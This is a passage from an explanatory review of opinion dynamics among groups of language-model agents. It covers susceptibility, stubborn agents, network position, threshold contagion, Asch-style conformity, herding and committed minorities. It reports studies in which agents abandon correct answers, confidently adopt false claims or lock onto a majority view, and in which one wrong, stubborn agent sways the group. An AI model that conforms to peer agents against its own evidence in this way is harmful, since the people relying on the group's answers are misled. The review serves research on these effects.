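Real groups often go on disagreeing. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a version in which agents hold on to their initial opinions:

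x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = s<sub>i</sub> × Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>) × x<sub>i</sub>(0)

Here x<sub>i</sub>(t) is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight it gives to agent *j*. Each agent's weights add up to 1. Agent *i*'s susceptibility, s<sub>i</sub>, is the share of its next opinion that comes from the conversation, and the rest comes from its initial opinion. If every susceptibility is 1, the formula reduces to DeGroot's.

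*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives conditions under which the opinions settle. Each final opinion is then a fixed weighted mix of all the initial ones, so researchers can calculate how much each agent contributed to the outcome.

Susceptibility here is close to the trait that pairwise experiments measure. An agent with a susceptibility of 0.3 that hears one opposing opinion moves 30% of the way toward it. The influence weights correspond less closely to persuasiveness. They can differ for every pair, so *j* has a single level of persuasiveness only if all its listeners give it a similar weight. Each listener's weights also sum to 1, so an agent that hears only one other gives it a weight of 1 however badly it argues. If one persuader moves such an agent further than another does, the formula can represent this only as a change in the agent's susceptibility.

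### How a stubborn agent wins

Suppose agent A starts at 1 and agent B at 0, and each hears only the other. A's susceptibility is 0.2 and B's is 0.8. After one round both are at 0.8, because A has moved a fifth of the way to B and B has moved four-fifths of the way to A. In later rounds A's attachment to its initial opinion pulls it back up, and B follows. When they stop moving, both of these equations hold:

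x<sub>A</sub> = 0.2 x<sub>B</sub> + 0.8

x<sub>B</sub> = 0.8 x<sub>A</sub>

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x<sub>A</sub> = 0.8/0.84, or about 0.95, so x<sub>B</sub> is about 0.76. Their average is about 0.86. It would have been 0.5 if the two had been equally susceptible.

A wins without arguing any better than B, since each gives the other's opinion full weight. Influence over a group therefore comes partly from low susceptibility, which a researcher who saw only the outcome could easily mistake for persuasive skill.

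A third agent, C, has no attachment to its initial opinion. It hears both A and B but finds B far more convincing, so it gives B a weight of 0.8 and A a weight of 0.2. C settles at (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.8 × 0.76), or about 0.80. B is much more persuasive than A, but by this point it is arguing mostly for A's position.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, work out the extreme case. If one agent never moves and the others have no attachment to their initial opinions, everyone it can reach ends up agreeing with it, even if they give it very little weight. If the others do keep some attachment, the stubborn agent wins only a share of the outcome, and the share depends on its position. Take six agents, one of which never moves, while the other five have a susceptibility of 0.8 and weigh all their contacts equally. By the formulas in the paper, the stubborn agent's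 initial opinion makes up this much of the final average:

| Position of the stubborn agent | Share of the final average |
|---|---|
| Center of a star, where the others hear only the center | 83% |
| Anywhere in a group where everyone hears everyone | 54% |
| Edge of a star | 40% |

In experiments by Abedini and colleagues, one agent in a group of six defended a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On average, the others dropped right answers 65% of the time when that agent was at the center of a star network, 33% when every agent heard every other, and 24% when it was at the star's edge. The same model with the same instructions had nearly three times as much effect at the center as at the edge, and nobody could have predicted that difference from measurements of the model alone.

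### Susceptibility as a slope

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured the susceptibility of single agents and then checked what happened in a group. They asked ten yes-or-no questions about each of 56 human values, such as equality, curiosity and respect for tradition. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value. Before answering, the agent being tested read answers from five other agents. The researchers had pushed some of these five toward an extreme by instructing them to embrace or reject the value.

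The researchers varied this pressure and fitted a straight line to the results:

y = βx̄ + c

The average score of the answers the agent read is x̄, and its own score is y. The slope, β, is its susceptibility. At 0 the agent ignores the others, and at 1 its score moves a full point for every point of change in theirs. These are the averages over all 56 values:

| Model | Average slope |
|---|---|
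| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

A slope has an advantage over a count of changed answers because random variation makes the slope less certain without biasing it, and the constant, c, accounts for whatever opinion the model would have expressed anyway. But a straight line doesn't fit every value well. It explained 68% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers on average, but less than 1% for the value it fitted worst.

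The slope varied more between values than between models. Qwen3 8B was hard to move on true friendship and self-discipline and easy to move on preserving a public image. It also responded more strongly to five agents with different backgrounds than to five near-identical ones, even when the average of what it read was about the same. A weighted average can't represent this difference, and an experiment with one persuader can't detect it.

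Liu, Liu and Shen tested whether the slope predicts what happens in a group by arranging copies of Qwen3 8B in layers of five. Each agent read all the answers from the layer before, and the researchers applied pressure only to the first layer. They compared three values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer passes on a fraction of the shift equal to the slope, then 94%, 21% and 2% of the original shift should remain after three more layers. The results followed this pattern, with the shift lasting through the layers for the value with the highest slope and soon disappearing for the one with the lowest.

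This is fairly direct evidence that a measurement on single agents can predict spread, but it compares three topics within one model. Nobody has yet checked whether layers of Gemma pass on more than layers of Llama, as the table suggests they would.

A value can also spread between agents with little persuasion. In another test, one agent planned a text, a second drafted it and a third revised it. Only the planner was instructed to favor a certain value, but the effect of that instruction was almost undiminished in the final text. The drafter and reviser may have just been doing their job of following the plan.

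### Rankings that disagree

Some of the slopes match the pairwise experiments. Gemma 3 27B was also the easiest model to persuade in the study by Laustsen and colleagues, and GPT-4o was also fairly resistant in *Persuade Me If You Can*. But Llama 3.3 70B, which has the lowest slope of the five, was among the easiest to persuade in that paper.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a third measurement of susceptibility in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. They had five copies of the same model discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, converted the messages to numbers, and fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinion change to them. Llama 3.3's average susceptibility was 0.90, the second highest of the five models tested, after Mistral Large's 0.98. GPT-4o mini's was the lowest, at 0.82.

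The conversations differed in ways that could explain much of this. Noah is fictional, so no model had an opinion about him from its training, whereas a model may have firm views on equality or friendship. Agents in the study by He and colleagues were also told to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions, which probably raised every model's susceptibility. *Persuade Me If You Can* relied on ratings that, for Llama, often didn't match the model's written position.

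The agents' contexts also differed. In *ValueFlow*, the agent under test had no earlier answer of its own in its context. Laustsen and colleagues found Qwen easier to persuade than Llama under that condition. *ValueFlow* found the same order, although its Qwen model is newer and much smaller than theirs.

A model's susceptibility may also depend on which other models are in its group. When He and colleagues put one copy of each model into a mixed group, Mistral Large had the lowest fitted susceptibility instead of the highest. DeepSeek V3 placed about two-thirds of its influence weight on Mistral and Qwen 2.5 placed half, while GPT-4o mini and Llama placed none. These apparently very large pair effects come from a single conversation in which each model had a different starting position. Mistral's position, rather than Mistral itself, may have persuaded DeepSeek, and a repeat with the positions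 swapped might give quite different weights.

### Being shown a message and being influenced by it

An agent in a group of 24 may have 23 messages in its context and respond to only two or three of them. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates exposure (what an agent could read) from realized influence (what affects its opinion). The usual models assume the two are the same.

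In their model, each source gets a score from each reader: how much the reader is exposed to it, multiplied by its standing in the network. A source has high standing if many agents read it, especially agents who are widely read themselves. Writing q<sub>ij</sub> for the score and *h* for the width of the reader's attention, source *j*'s influence on reader *i* is:

c<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>ij</sub><sup>1/h</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> q<sub>ik</sub><sup>1/h</sup>

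Suppose a reader's scores for three sources are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The width determines how the reader's attention is divided:

| Width of attention | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (*h* = 0.25) | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Proportional (*h* = 1) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Wide (*h* = 4) | 37% | 33% | 30% |

When a reader's attention is narrow, a source with a modest lead in exposure or standing has almost all the influence on that reader. If many readers favor the same source, it gets most of the reach in the group, even if each of its messages is no more persuasive than those from other sources.

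This also limits what a group can learn. If every agent starts with an independent estimate and the final answer weights these estimates by q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and so on, the answer is only as reliable as an equal average of 1/Σq<sub>i</sub>² estimates. That number is 24 when 24 agents have equal weight, but only 2 when two agents have half the weight each, however many others are in the group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that when attention is narrow enough and most agents favor the same source, the number stays at 8 or below no matter how large the group grows. Wide attention raises the number, but it equals the size of the group only if everyone has the same number of contacts.

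The experiment used 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each of which held a different clue to a puzzle. A confident copy with the wrong answer occupied the most influential position. Because all the agents were the same model, the wrong answer spread because of its holder's position, not greater ability. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. Lowering a source's weight as it gained more of the group's attention also helped, raising accuracy from 10% to 61% over the discussion even with narrow attention.

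However, the software calculated the influence weights and then showed each agent only the top sources, which together made up 90% of the total weight. A message with a low weight never entered the context, so the experiment varied exposure and didn't measure the models' attention. The results show the danger of letting every agent read the same few sources, but they don't show that a model ignores most of what is in its context.

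A direct test would put all 23 messages in the context, remove them one at a time, and record how much the answer changes. If most removals made no difference, attention would be narrow in the sense the theory requires. The test would also improve estimates of reach, which multiply the number of exposures by the effect of each one. Measuring a message's effect when the persuadee reads it alone could greatly overstate its effect when read alongside 22 others.

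### Where the Friedkin-Johnsen model fits

Abedini and colleagues report the strongest support for the Friedkin-Johnsen model. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in groups of four to eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. In each round, the agents stated a probability for every option. The fitted model explained 85–98% of the variation in these probabilities, depending on the language model and the questions. When fitted only to the conversation up to round 7, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

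These figures are impressive, but late rounds are fairly easy to predict because opinions had usually settled within ten rounds. A forecast of no change might also have done well. A harder test is to predict the changes from one round to the next, ideally in conversations not used for fitting.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026) used that harder test in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their answers over five rounds, each reading one neighbor. In runs not used for fitting, the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models explained only 4–13% of the round-to-round changes. The two papers also differ in their tasks and language models, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap. Still, a high score for predicting opinions doesn't guarantee a good account of how they change.

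The instructions can also produce a good fit. DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's model almost perfectly when discussing Noah, but it had been told to combine other people's messages with its own opinion, which is close to being told to average. The prompts in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) are even more explicit, with instructions for "self-confident" agents to rely more on their own previous opinions. Parameters from such experiments partly measure how well a model follows directions.

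### The opinions models bring with them

An agent in the Friedkin-Johnsen model returns to its initial opinion. A language model may instead return to an opinion it acquired in training, whatever position the researcher assigned it. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested this by adding a third source of opinion:

x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = λ<sub>avg</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>(t) + λ<sub>0</sub> x<sub>i</sub>(0) + λ<sub>b</sub> b

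The built-in opinion, *b*, is the same for every copy of a model on a given topic. The three λ weights add up to 1 and set how much the current opinions, the initial opinion and the built-in opinion each contribute.

The researchers gave 30 copies of a language model a range of positions on climate change, vaccines or gun control and had them exchange posts. Accounting for the model's built-in opinion cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Adding attachment to initial opinions, the only difference between Friedkin-Johnsen and DeGroot, barely improved the predictions, and its weight never exceeded 0.04. Assuming that agents put extra trust in neighbors who already agreed with them didn't help much either.

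If λ<sub>0</sub> is zero, the only stable outcome is for every agent to hold opinion *b*, even if λ<sub>b</sub> is small. Persuasiveness and susceptibility then affect how quickly the group gets there and by what route, but not where it ends up. On gun control, the fitted weight on Qwen3's initial opinions was exactly zero. In a group made up of different models, each would pull toward its own built-in opinion, so the two traits would help decide the result.

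The fitted weights also show how much the neighbors mattered. Most of an agent's next opinion was simply its current one, which mainly determines the speed of change. Leaving that part out, the neighbors' share of the remaining weight was:

| Model | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 21% | 49% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3 | 33% | 16% | 44% |

Llama was the least affected by its neighbors on two of the three topics, but Gemma was the most affected on gun control and the least affected on vaccines.

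Probine and colleagues point out that the built-in opinion could come partly from the wording of the prompts or the software that converted posts into numbers, as well as from training. Until an agent had posted, its score came from the prompt describing its position. If prompts and posts generally scored differently, that difference would look like a shift toward a shared opinion. The prompts also repeatedly restated each agent's assigned position, which makes the tiny weight on initial opinions more surprising.

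These results conflict less with those of Abedini and colleagues than they seem to. Abedini's ordinary agents answered each question independently before the discussion, so their initial opinions were already the model's built-in ones. Returning to the initial opinion was therefore much the same as returning to the built-in one, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model can fit well in either case. Probine's agents started from positions that the researchers had assigned, so the two opinions could differ, and the built-in opinion had more influence on the agents than the assigned one.

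Strong built-in tendencies could also explain why the shape of a network sometimes makes little difference. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured how single agents of eight models update their confidence, then used the results to simulate up to 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity did not explain the outcome, and populations of four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims. Rearranging agents changes less when they all update in the same way. The stubborn agent in Abedini's star network had a strong effect from the center because it differed from the other agents.

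### Opinions outside the initial range

In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, each member's new belief is a weighted average of earlier beliefs, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. A group whose members start out 50–60% sure of a diagnosis can therefore never become 90% sure. But in one of Pokharel and Dantu's conversations, the probability that copies of Llama 3.1 70B gave to the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any copy's starting probability.

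In 77% of Llama's conversations, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the initial range, compared with 23% for Qwen3 32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden opinion that keeps pulling each agent toward it, similar to Probine's built-in opinion but separate for each agent. For Llama, the hidden opinion also improved predictions in new conversations, raising the share of changes explained from about 5% to 44%. It made no clear difference on average for Qwen3 and made predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The evidence for hidden opinions therefore comes from one older model and ten medical cases.

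Another explanation is that the agents treat agreement as evidence. If two doctors start with even odds and each becomes 70% sure from a separate test, the combined odds are (7/3)², a probability of about 84%, so both should be more confident than either was alone. Copies of one model reading the same symptoms have no separate evidence, so the same rise in confidence would be a mistake. Llama's groups, which left the initial range most often, reached the right diagnosis in 43% of conversations, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

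### When the traits are known exactly

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) removed the uncertainty about susceptibility by storing each agent's belief as a probability in software rather than leaving it to the language model. One model turned the belief into a remark, another scored the remark, and the software updated the listeners' beliefs with a formula, using a level of stubbornness the researchers had chosen.

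In groups of 20 that included some stubborn agents, the Friedkin-Johnsen prediction explained 93–99% of the variation in final beliefs. Because the software did the updating, this shows that the predictions can remain accurate after translation into words and back, but not that language models naturally update this way.

When every agent was easily persuaded, the predictions often failed. Each group started with an average belief of 0.50 and should have stayed near it. Groups using GPT-5.4 did, and those using GPT-5.4 mini ended at 0.44, but the average fell to 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The updating rule was the same in every case, so the drift must have come from how the models worded or scored the remarks.

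A small distortion in how messages come across can greatly shift the final opinion of a susceptible group. Suppose every agent has susceptibility *s* and, in each round, messages come across as *d* lower than the speakers' real opinions. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this lowers the group's final opinion by d × s/(1 − s). With a distortion of 0.02, the drop is 0.08 if susceptibility is 0.8, but 0.38 if it is 0.95. A pairwise experiment would need thousands of conversations to detect a distortion that small.

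Most of these studies estimated their parameters from the group conversations they were trying to explain. A stronger test would measure each model's unprompted opinions in isolation, and its persuasive reach and susceptibility in pairs, then predict the outcome for new groups before they talk. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than one based only on the models' own opinions. That may be difficult, because in Probine's experiments, formulas with no influence between agents gave the most accurate predictions for several combinations of model and topic.

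## When adoption depends on how many others already agree

In an averaging model of opinion, a persuadee that moves toward three persuaders would have moved part of the way toward just one of them. Some things instead spread by simple contagion, where a single contact can be enough to pass them on, as with a cold or a piece of gossip. Others spread by complex contagion, where people adopt something only after several of their contacts have, which is how many people would decide to join a strike.

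In a simple contagion where each exposure independently has a probability *p* of causing adoption, the probability of having adopted after *m* exposures is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. Suppose agent A follows this rule for a false claim, with *p* equal to 20%. Agent B never adopts the claim when only one or two agents endorse it, but always does when three do.

| Agents endorsing the claim | A adopts | B adopts |
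|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 49% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% |

In pairwise tests, B's susceptibility is zero however many persuaders and claims the researcher adds, because B never meets more than one persuader at a time. But in a team where three other agents share the same mistake, A resists it about half the time and B always adopts it. Pairwise tests also mismeasure persuasiveness. Every persuader scores zero when alone with B, yet the third one to speak changes B's answer every time.

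An experiment's design can also rule out thresholds. Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, studied how news of protests and violence spread among 128 agents with five contacts each. A simple-contagion model with two transmission rates, one for each of two personality groups, described the spread well. But the software asked an agent separately about each contact that had shared the news, so each exposure was independent and more sharers could only give the agent more chances to share it.

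### Response curves in single agents

Researchers can look for a threshold by telling an agent that 0, 1, 2 or more others endorse a claim and plotting a response curve of how often it adopts the claim at each level.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* measured such curves for two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B. The claims were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model can't know from its training. The prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted the forecast and that the others had not weighed in. The curves were S-shaped, with little adoption at first, a steep rise, and then a plateau. The researchers defined the threshold as the number of accepting peers at which the probability of adoption reached 50%.

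Credibility, expertise and prior belief all changed the threshold. Mistral needed about 2 peers to accept a plausible temperature, 5 for a borderline one and 10 for an implausible one. Qwen needed 3 experts to accept a plausible forecast, but 9.4 unreliable sources (interpolated between whole numbers) to accept the same one. It also needed more support for a forecast of 22°C when prompted to expect a heat wave or a cold snap. Personality instructions had the largest effect. Credulous agents accepted even implausible forecasts from one peer, while hardened agents never accepted any.

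The S-shape itself is weaker evidence than these shifts, because the standard instructions came close to telling the agent to have a threshold. They said that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found S-shaped curves without such an instruction. They reminded a model of its earlier yes-or-no answer and told it what percentage of its peers had answered the opposite. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority disagreed. Moving a model from yes to no also took a different amount of pressure than moving it from no to yes, so one question can need two curves.

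More recent models responded to even one other participant's choice. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose among four options, either alone or after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the same word.

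A single participant who gave a word that the model sometimes gave unprompted raised that word's share of the model's choices by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. Most of the growth came by the fifth participant. When the model had never given the word, ten participants raised its share by 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favorite, but had no effect if it was far in meaning. A pairwise test, with only one other participant, would show that these models are susceptible but would miss more than half of the effect that ten participants have.

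These figures are averages, which can hide thresholds. If the answer to one question flips after one participant, another after two and a third after five, the average rises gradually even though each curve is a single step. Researchers therefore need to examine the curve for each question as well as the average.

### Number, agreement and independence

The effect of three endorsements may depend on what the rest of the group says. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) kept the number of other agents at six and varied how many gave the same wrong answer. Llama 3 70B's conformity rate was 69.9% when all six agreed and 32.6% when three did. But in one set-up, Qwen2 72B conformed more to a majority of five (39.9%) than to a unanimous six (30.0%), so conformity doesn't always rise with the number of agents who agree.

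One dissenter can free people from group pressure. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, participants went along with a group's obvious error about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% if one other person gave the right answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, looked for a similar effect in 12 open models by showing them seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. Some of the prompts assigned the model and its peers to groups, such as "Blue" and "Green".

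| Who gives the wrong answer | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 13.3% | | |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference to how often the models gave up their own answer for the majority's, and an outsider who contradicted the model's own group increased this conformity. Developers who add a dissenting agent as a safeguard therefore can't assume it will work as it does with people. Asking the models to reason first helped more, cutting conformity to unlabeled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

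None of these experiments varied whether the sources were independent. Ten agents that each checked a claim provide much better evidence than ten that copied the same post, and a persuadee that weighs evidence should respond more to the first group. A fuller test would change one feature at a time:

| What the researcher varies | What stays the same | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources that endorse the claim, from 0 to 10 | No source disagrees | Where adoption starts and levels off |
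| Share of sources that agree | Total number of sources | The effect of dissent |
| Total number of sources | Share that agree | Whether the agent responds to the count or the share |
| Whether the sources checked the claim separately or copied it | Number and wording of messages | Whether the agent treats agreement as evidence |
| Whether the messages come from one source or several | Number and wording of messages | Whether repetition alone is enough |

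As in tests with a single persuader, each combination needs many runs, a baseline with no endorsements, and both true and false claims.

### How a group gets stuck

Response curves matter more in a group because each adoption adds to the pressure on everyone else. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed an agent a list of the other agents' opinions, asked which of two opinions it wanted to support, updated the list and moved to another agent. They repeated this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. One formula fitted almost all the curves:

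P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

P is the probability that the agent supports opinion A. The group's current position, *m*, runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* is the model's own bias toward A. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split supports A 69% of the time, and a large group that starts evenly divided will settle on A. But if 80% of the group starts with B, an agent supports A only 17% of the time, and the majority for B grows to about 94%. The tipping point is about 72% support for B, and a group that starts below it settles on A.

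If *h* is 0.3, an agent that sees an even split supports A 77% of the time instead of 69%, and the group returns to A from any starting point. In general, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members are biased against only if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β), which is about 0.27 when β is 2. A modest difference in the agents' individual bias can therefore determine whether the group can get stuck.

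More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and 30% for GPT-5 mini. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents discussing how to classify gender. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In the Boston temperature experiment, groups also kept believing a forecast after the researchers withdrew the permanent believers who had spread it.

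De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more often can look like a majority and tip the group. But the agents in this experiment saw no arguments or evidence and had no record of their own earlier opinion. Following the majority is a natural response to such a prompt, and a group that debated the issue might be harder to trap.

### Committed minorities

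Conventions, such as which name to use for something, have no right answer, so the reason to adopt one is that others use it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired LLM agents at random from groups of 24. Both agents in a pair chose a name from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent's memory held only its last five rounds. Whole groups settled on one name without central coordination, usually within 15 rounds per agent.

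Some names won more often even when agents with no history chose evenly between them. Results from Llama 3.1 70B show how this can happen. An agent that had failed to match after playing M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed after playing Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents with no history would miss this bias, because it appears only after an agent has interacted with others.

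The researchers then added committed agents that always used the losing name. The smallest share of the group that could overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. It also depended on which of the two names the group had started with. An experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%.

Committed agents' position in the network matters as well. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the same kind of game on networks of 10,000 agents, using choice probabilities recorded from four models. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least-connected positions. Well-connected agents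 mattered much more here than in most of Watts and Dodds's simulations, perhaps because the committed agents never gave way and met the same contacts repeatedly.

Tests in which any agent can meet any other may make a group look more resistant to a minority than it is. To overturn the convention that Phi-4 agents preferred, a randomly placed minority had to be 29% of the group when everyone could meet, but only 13% when each agent had four fixed contacts. With Llama 3.1 70B, the minority had to be larger when contacts were fixed, at 31% compared with 24% when everyone could meet.

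Complex contagion also changes which networks help a belief spread. In a clustered network, where an agent's contacts are often linked to one another, the agent is more likely to hear the same claim from several of them. In the Boston experiment, a borderline forecast reached 67% of agents on average in clustered networks and 43% in random ones with the same number of links. In a simple contagion, those overlapping links would add little, because they would mostly lead to agents that had already heard the claim.

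### Herding in parallel worlds

Measuring how far a crowd departs from its members' own judgment requires knowing what its members would have chosen alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. In the new version, each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

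The researchers created 17 worlds for each of 13 models. In one world, 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent also saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In another eight, the software also sorted the songs by that number, which strengthened the influence. Nobody argued for a song, so agents could influence each other only through the counts.

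Two measures captured the effect. Divergence compares each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*, by summing *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all songs. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run in the same way. If a song wins 10% of recommendations in one world and 2% in another, the difference is 8 percentage points.

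Counts increased both measures for every model. On average, models diverged about nine times as much as people when titles were in random order and four times as much when the software sorted them. GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted titles, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people. More capable models diverged less. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 with sorted titles and −0.55 with random order, so the newest models may herd less than these did.

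The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal in the independent world did. This held for all 13 models in the sorted worlds and for 12 of them in the other worlds. The early agents ran on the same model as the later ones and had the same kinds of instructions, so their greater influence came from choosing first. An agent's reach can therefore depend on when it acts.

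In 15 of the 16 human markets, the songs people chose also matched independent tastes better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models showed no consistent improvement.

The comparison with people is approximate. People could listen to as many songs as they liked and download their favorites, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four titles. A title reveals little about a song, so the counts may have been the most useful information an agent had. When the researchers let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs, herding decreased but did not disappear.

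### From a response curve to a forecast

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether response curves can predict how far a post will spread. Their agents, all running Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after learning that *m* of the *k* accounts they followed supported it. The researchers measured the probability of sharing, f(m, k), with 200 queries for each combination of *m* and *k*.

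Whether an agent shared a post depended on both how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts almost never shared the post. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the same proportion, it shared 20–94% of the time, depending on the post. To be more likely than not to share, an agent with 20 contacts needed about 6 or 7 sharers, and one with 152 contacts needed roughly 12 to 18.

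A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for each of the other three posts. The same model can therefore behave almost as in a simple contagion for one message, where one contact sharing it is often enough, but need several contacts to share another.

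An agent in the simulation decided again each time another contact shared the post. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

Baumann and Starnini put this into a standard theory of cascades on networks, and the results closely matched full simulations with 1,000 agents, including the number of initial sharers needed for a post to spread widely. This is expected because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. We learn more from the failure of simpler versions. Using one average curve for all agents gave the wrong final audience by 17–38 percentage points on average in the most unequal network. The error disappeared when every agent had the same number of contacts.

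The average curve overestimated the spread of some posts and underestimated that of others, so no standard correction could fix it. The full measurement takes about two million queries per post, and it covers only one small model, which was instructed to maximize engagement.

One or two numbers are enough to describe an agent's response in some cases. If every exposure has the same probability *p* of causing adoption, regardless of earlier exposures, F becomes 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>, the rule that agent A followed. If the response rises linearly with the share of others who agree, the slope and the agent's starting opinion are enough. If all agents' curves have the same shape and differ only in position, the threshold is enough once researchers know the shape.

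*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* found evidence for this last case. The curves nearly coincided after the researchers shifted each one by its threshold, and a single dimension explained 98% of the variation in thresholds across claims, sources and personalities. Extreme personalities may account for much of that figure, since an agent that accepts everything or nothing has a similar threshold for every claim. Each agent always had ten peers, so the result doesn't show whether the threshold would stay the same with a hundred.

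One number can also be enough, depending on how a developer uses an agent. If the agent checks the work of only one other agent, its adoption rate after one message is the only point on the curve that matters, and a pairwise test measures it. If it reads three agents' reports before deciding, the test has to include cases where all three make the same mistake.

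## Whether the two traits describe models that talk to people

When a user persuades a chatbot that a rumor is true, the chatbot usually can't spread it to other users as a person could, because the change exists only in the context of that chat. The same model may tell someone else a minute later that the rumor is false. Persuasiveness and susceptibility can still describe what happens within each chat, but whether a belief passes from one user to another depends mainly on the software around the model.

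One model also holds many conversations at once, and all its copies share the same weaknesses. Suppose a misleading web page would fool one expert in 20. If 1,000 people each ask a different expert, about 50 get a wrong answer. If they all ask the same chatbot, nearly all of them may get a wrong answer, or almost none, and asking a second copy helps little.

Users choose what to discuss with a chatbot, and they often word the question in a way that suggests an answer. The people who see a chatbot's response to a claim are therefore mostly those who already have some interest in that claim. They may be easier or harder to persuade than participants in an experiment, who discuss whatever the researcher assigns.

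### How a claim can reach other users

Suppose a user argues for a false claim in one chat. The expected number of other people who come to believe it as a result is roughly:

K = s × c × n × r × p

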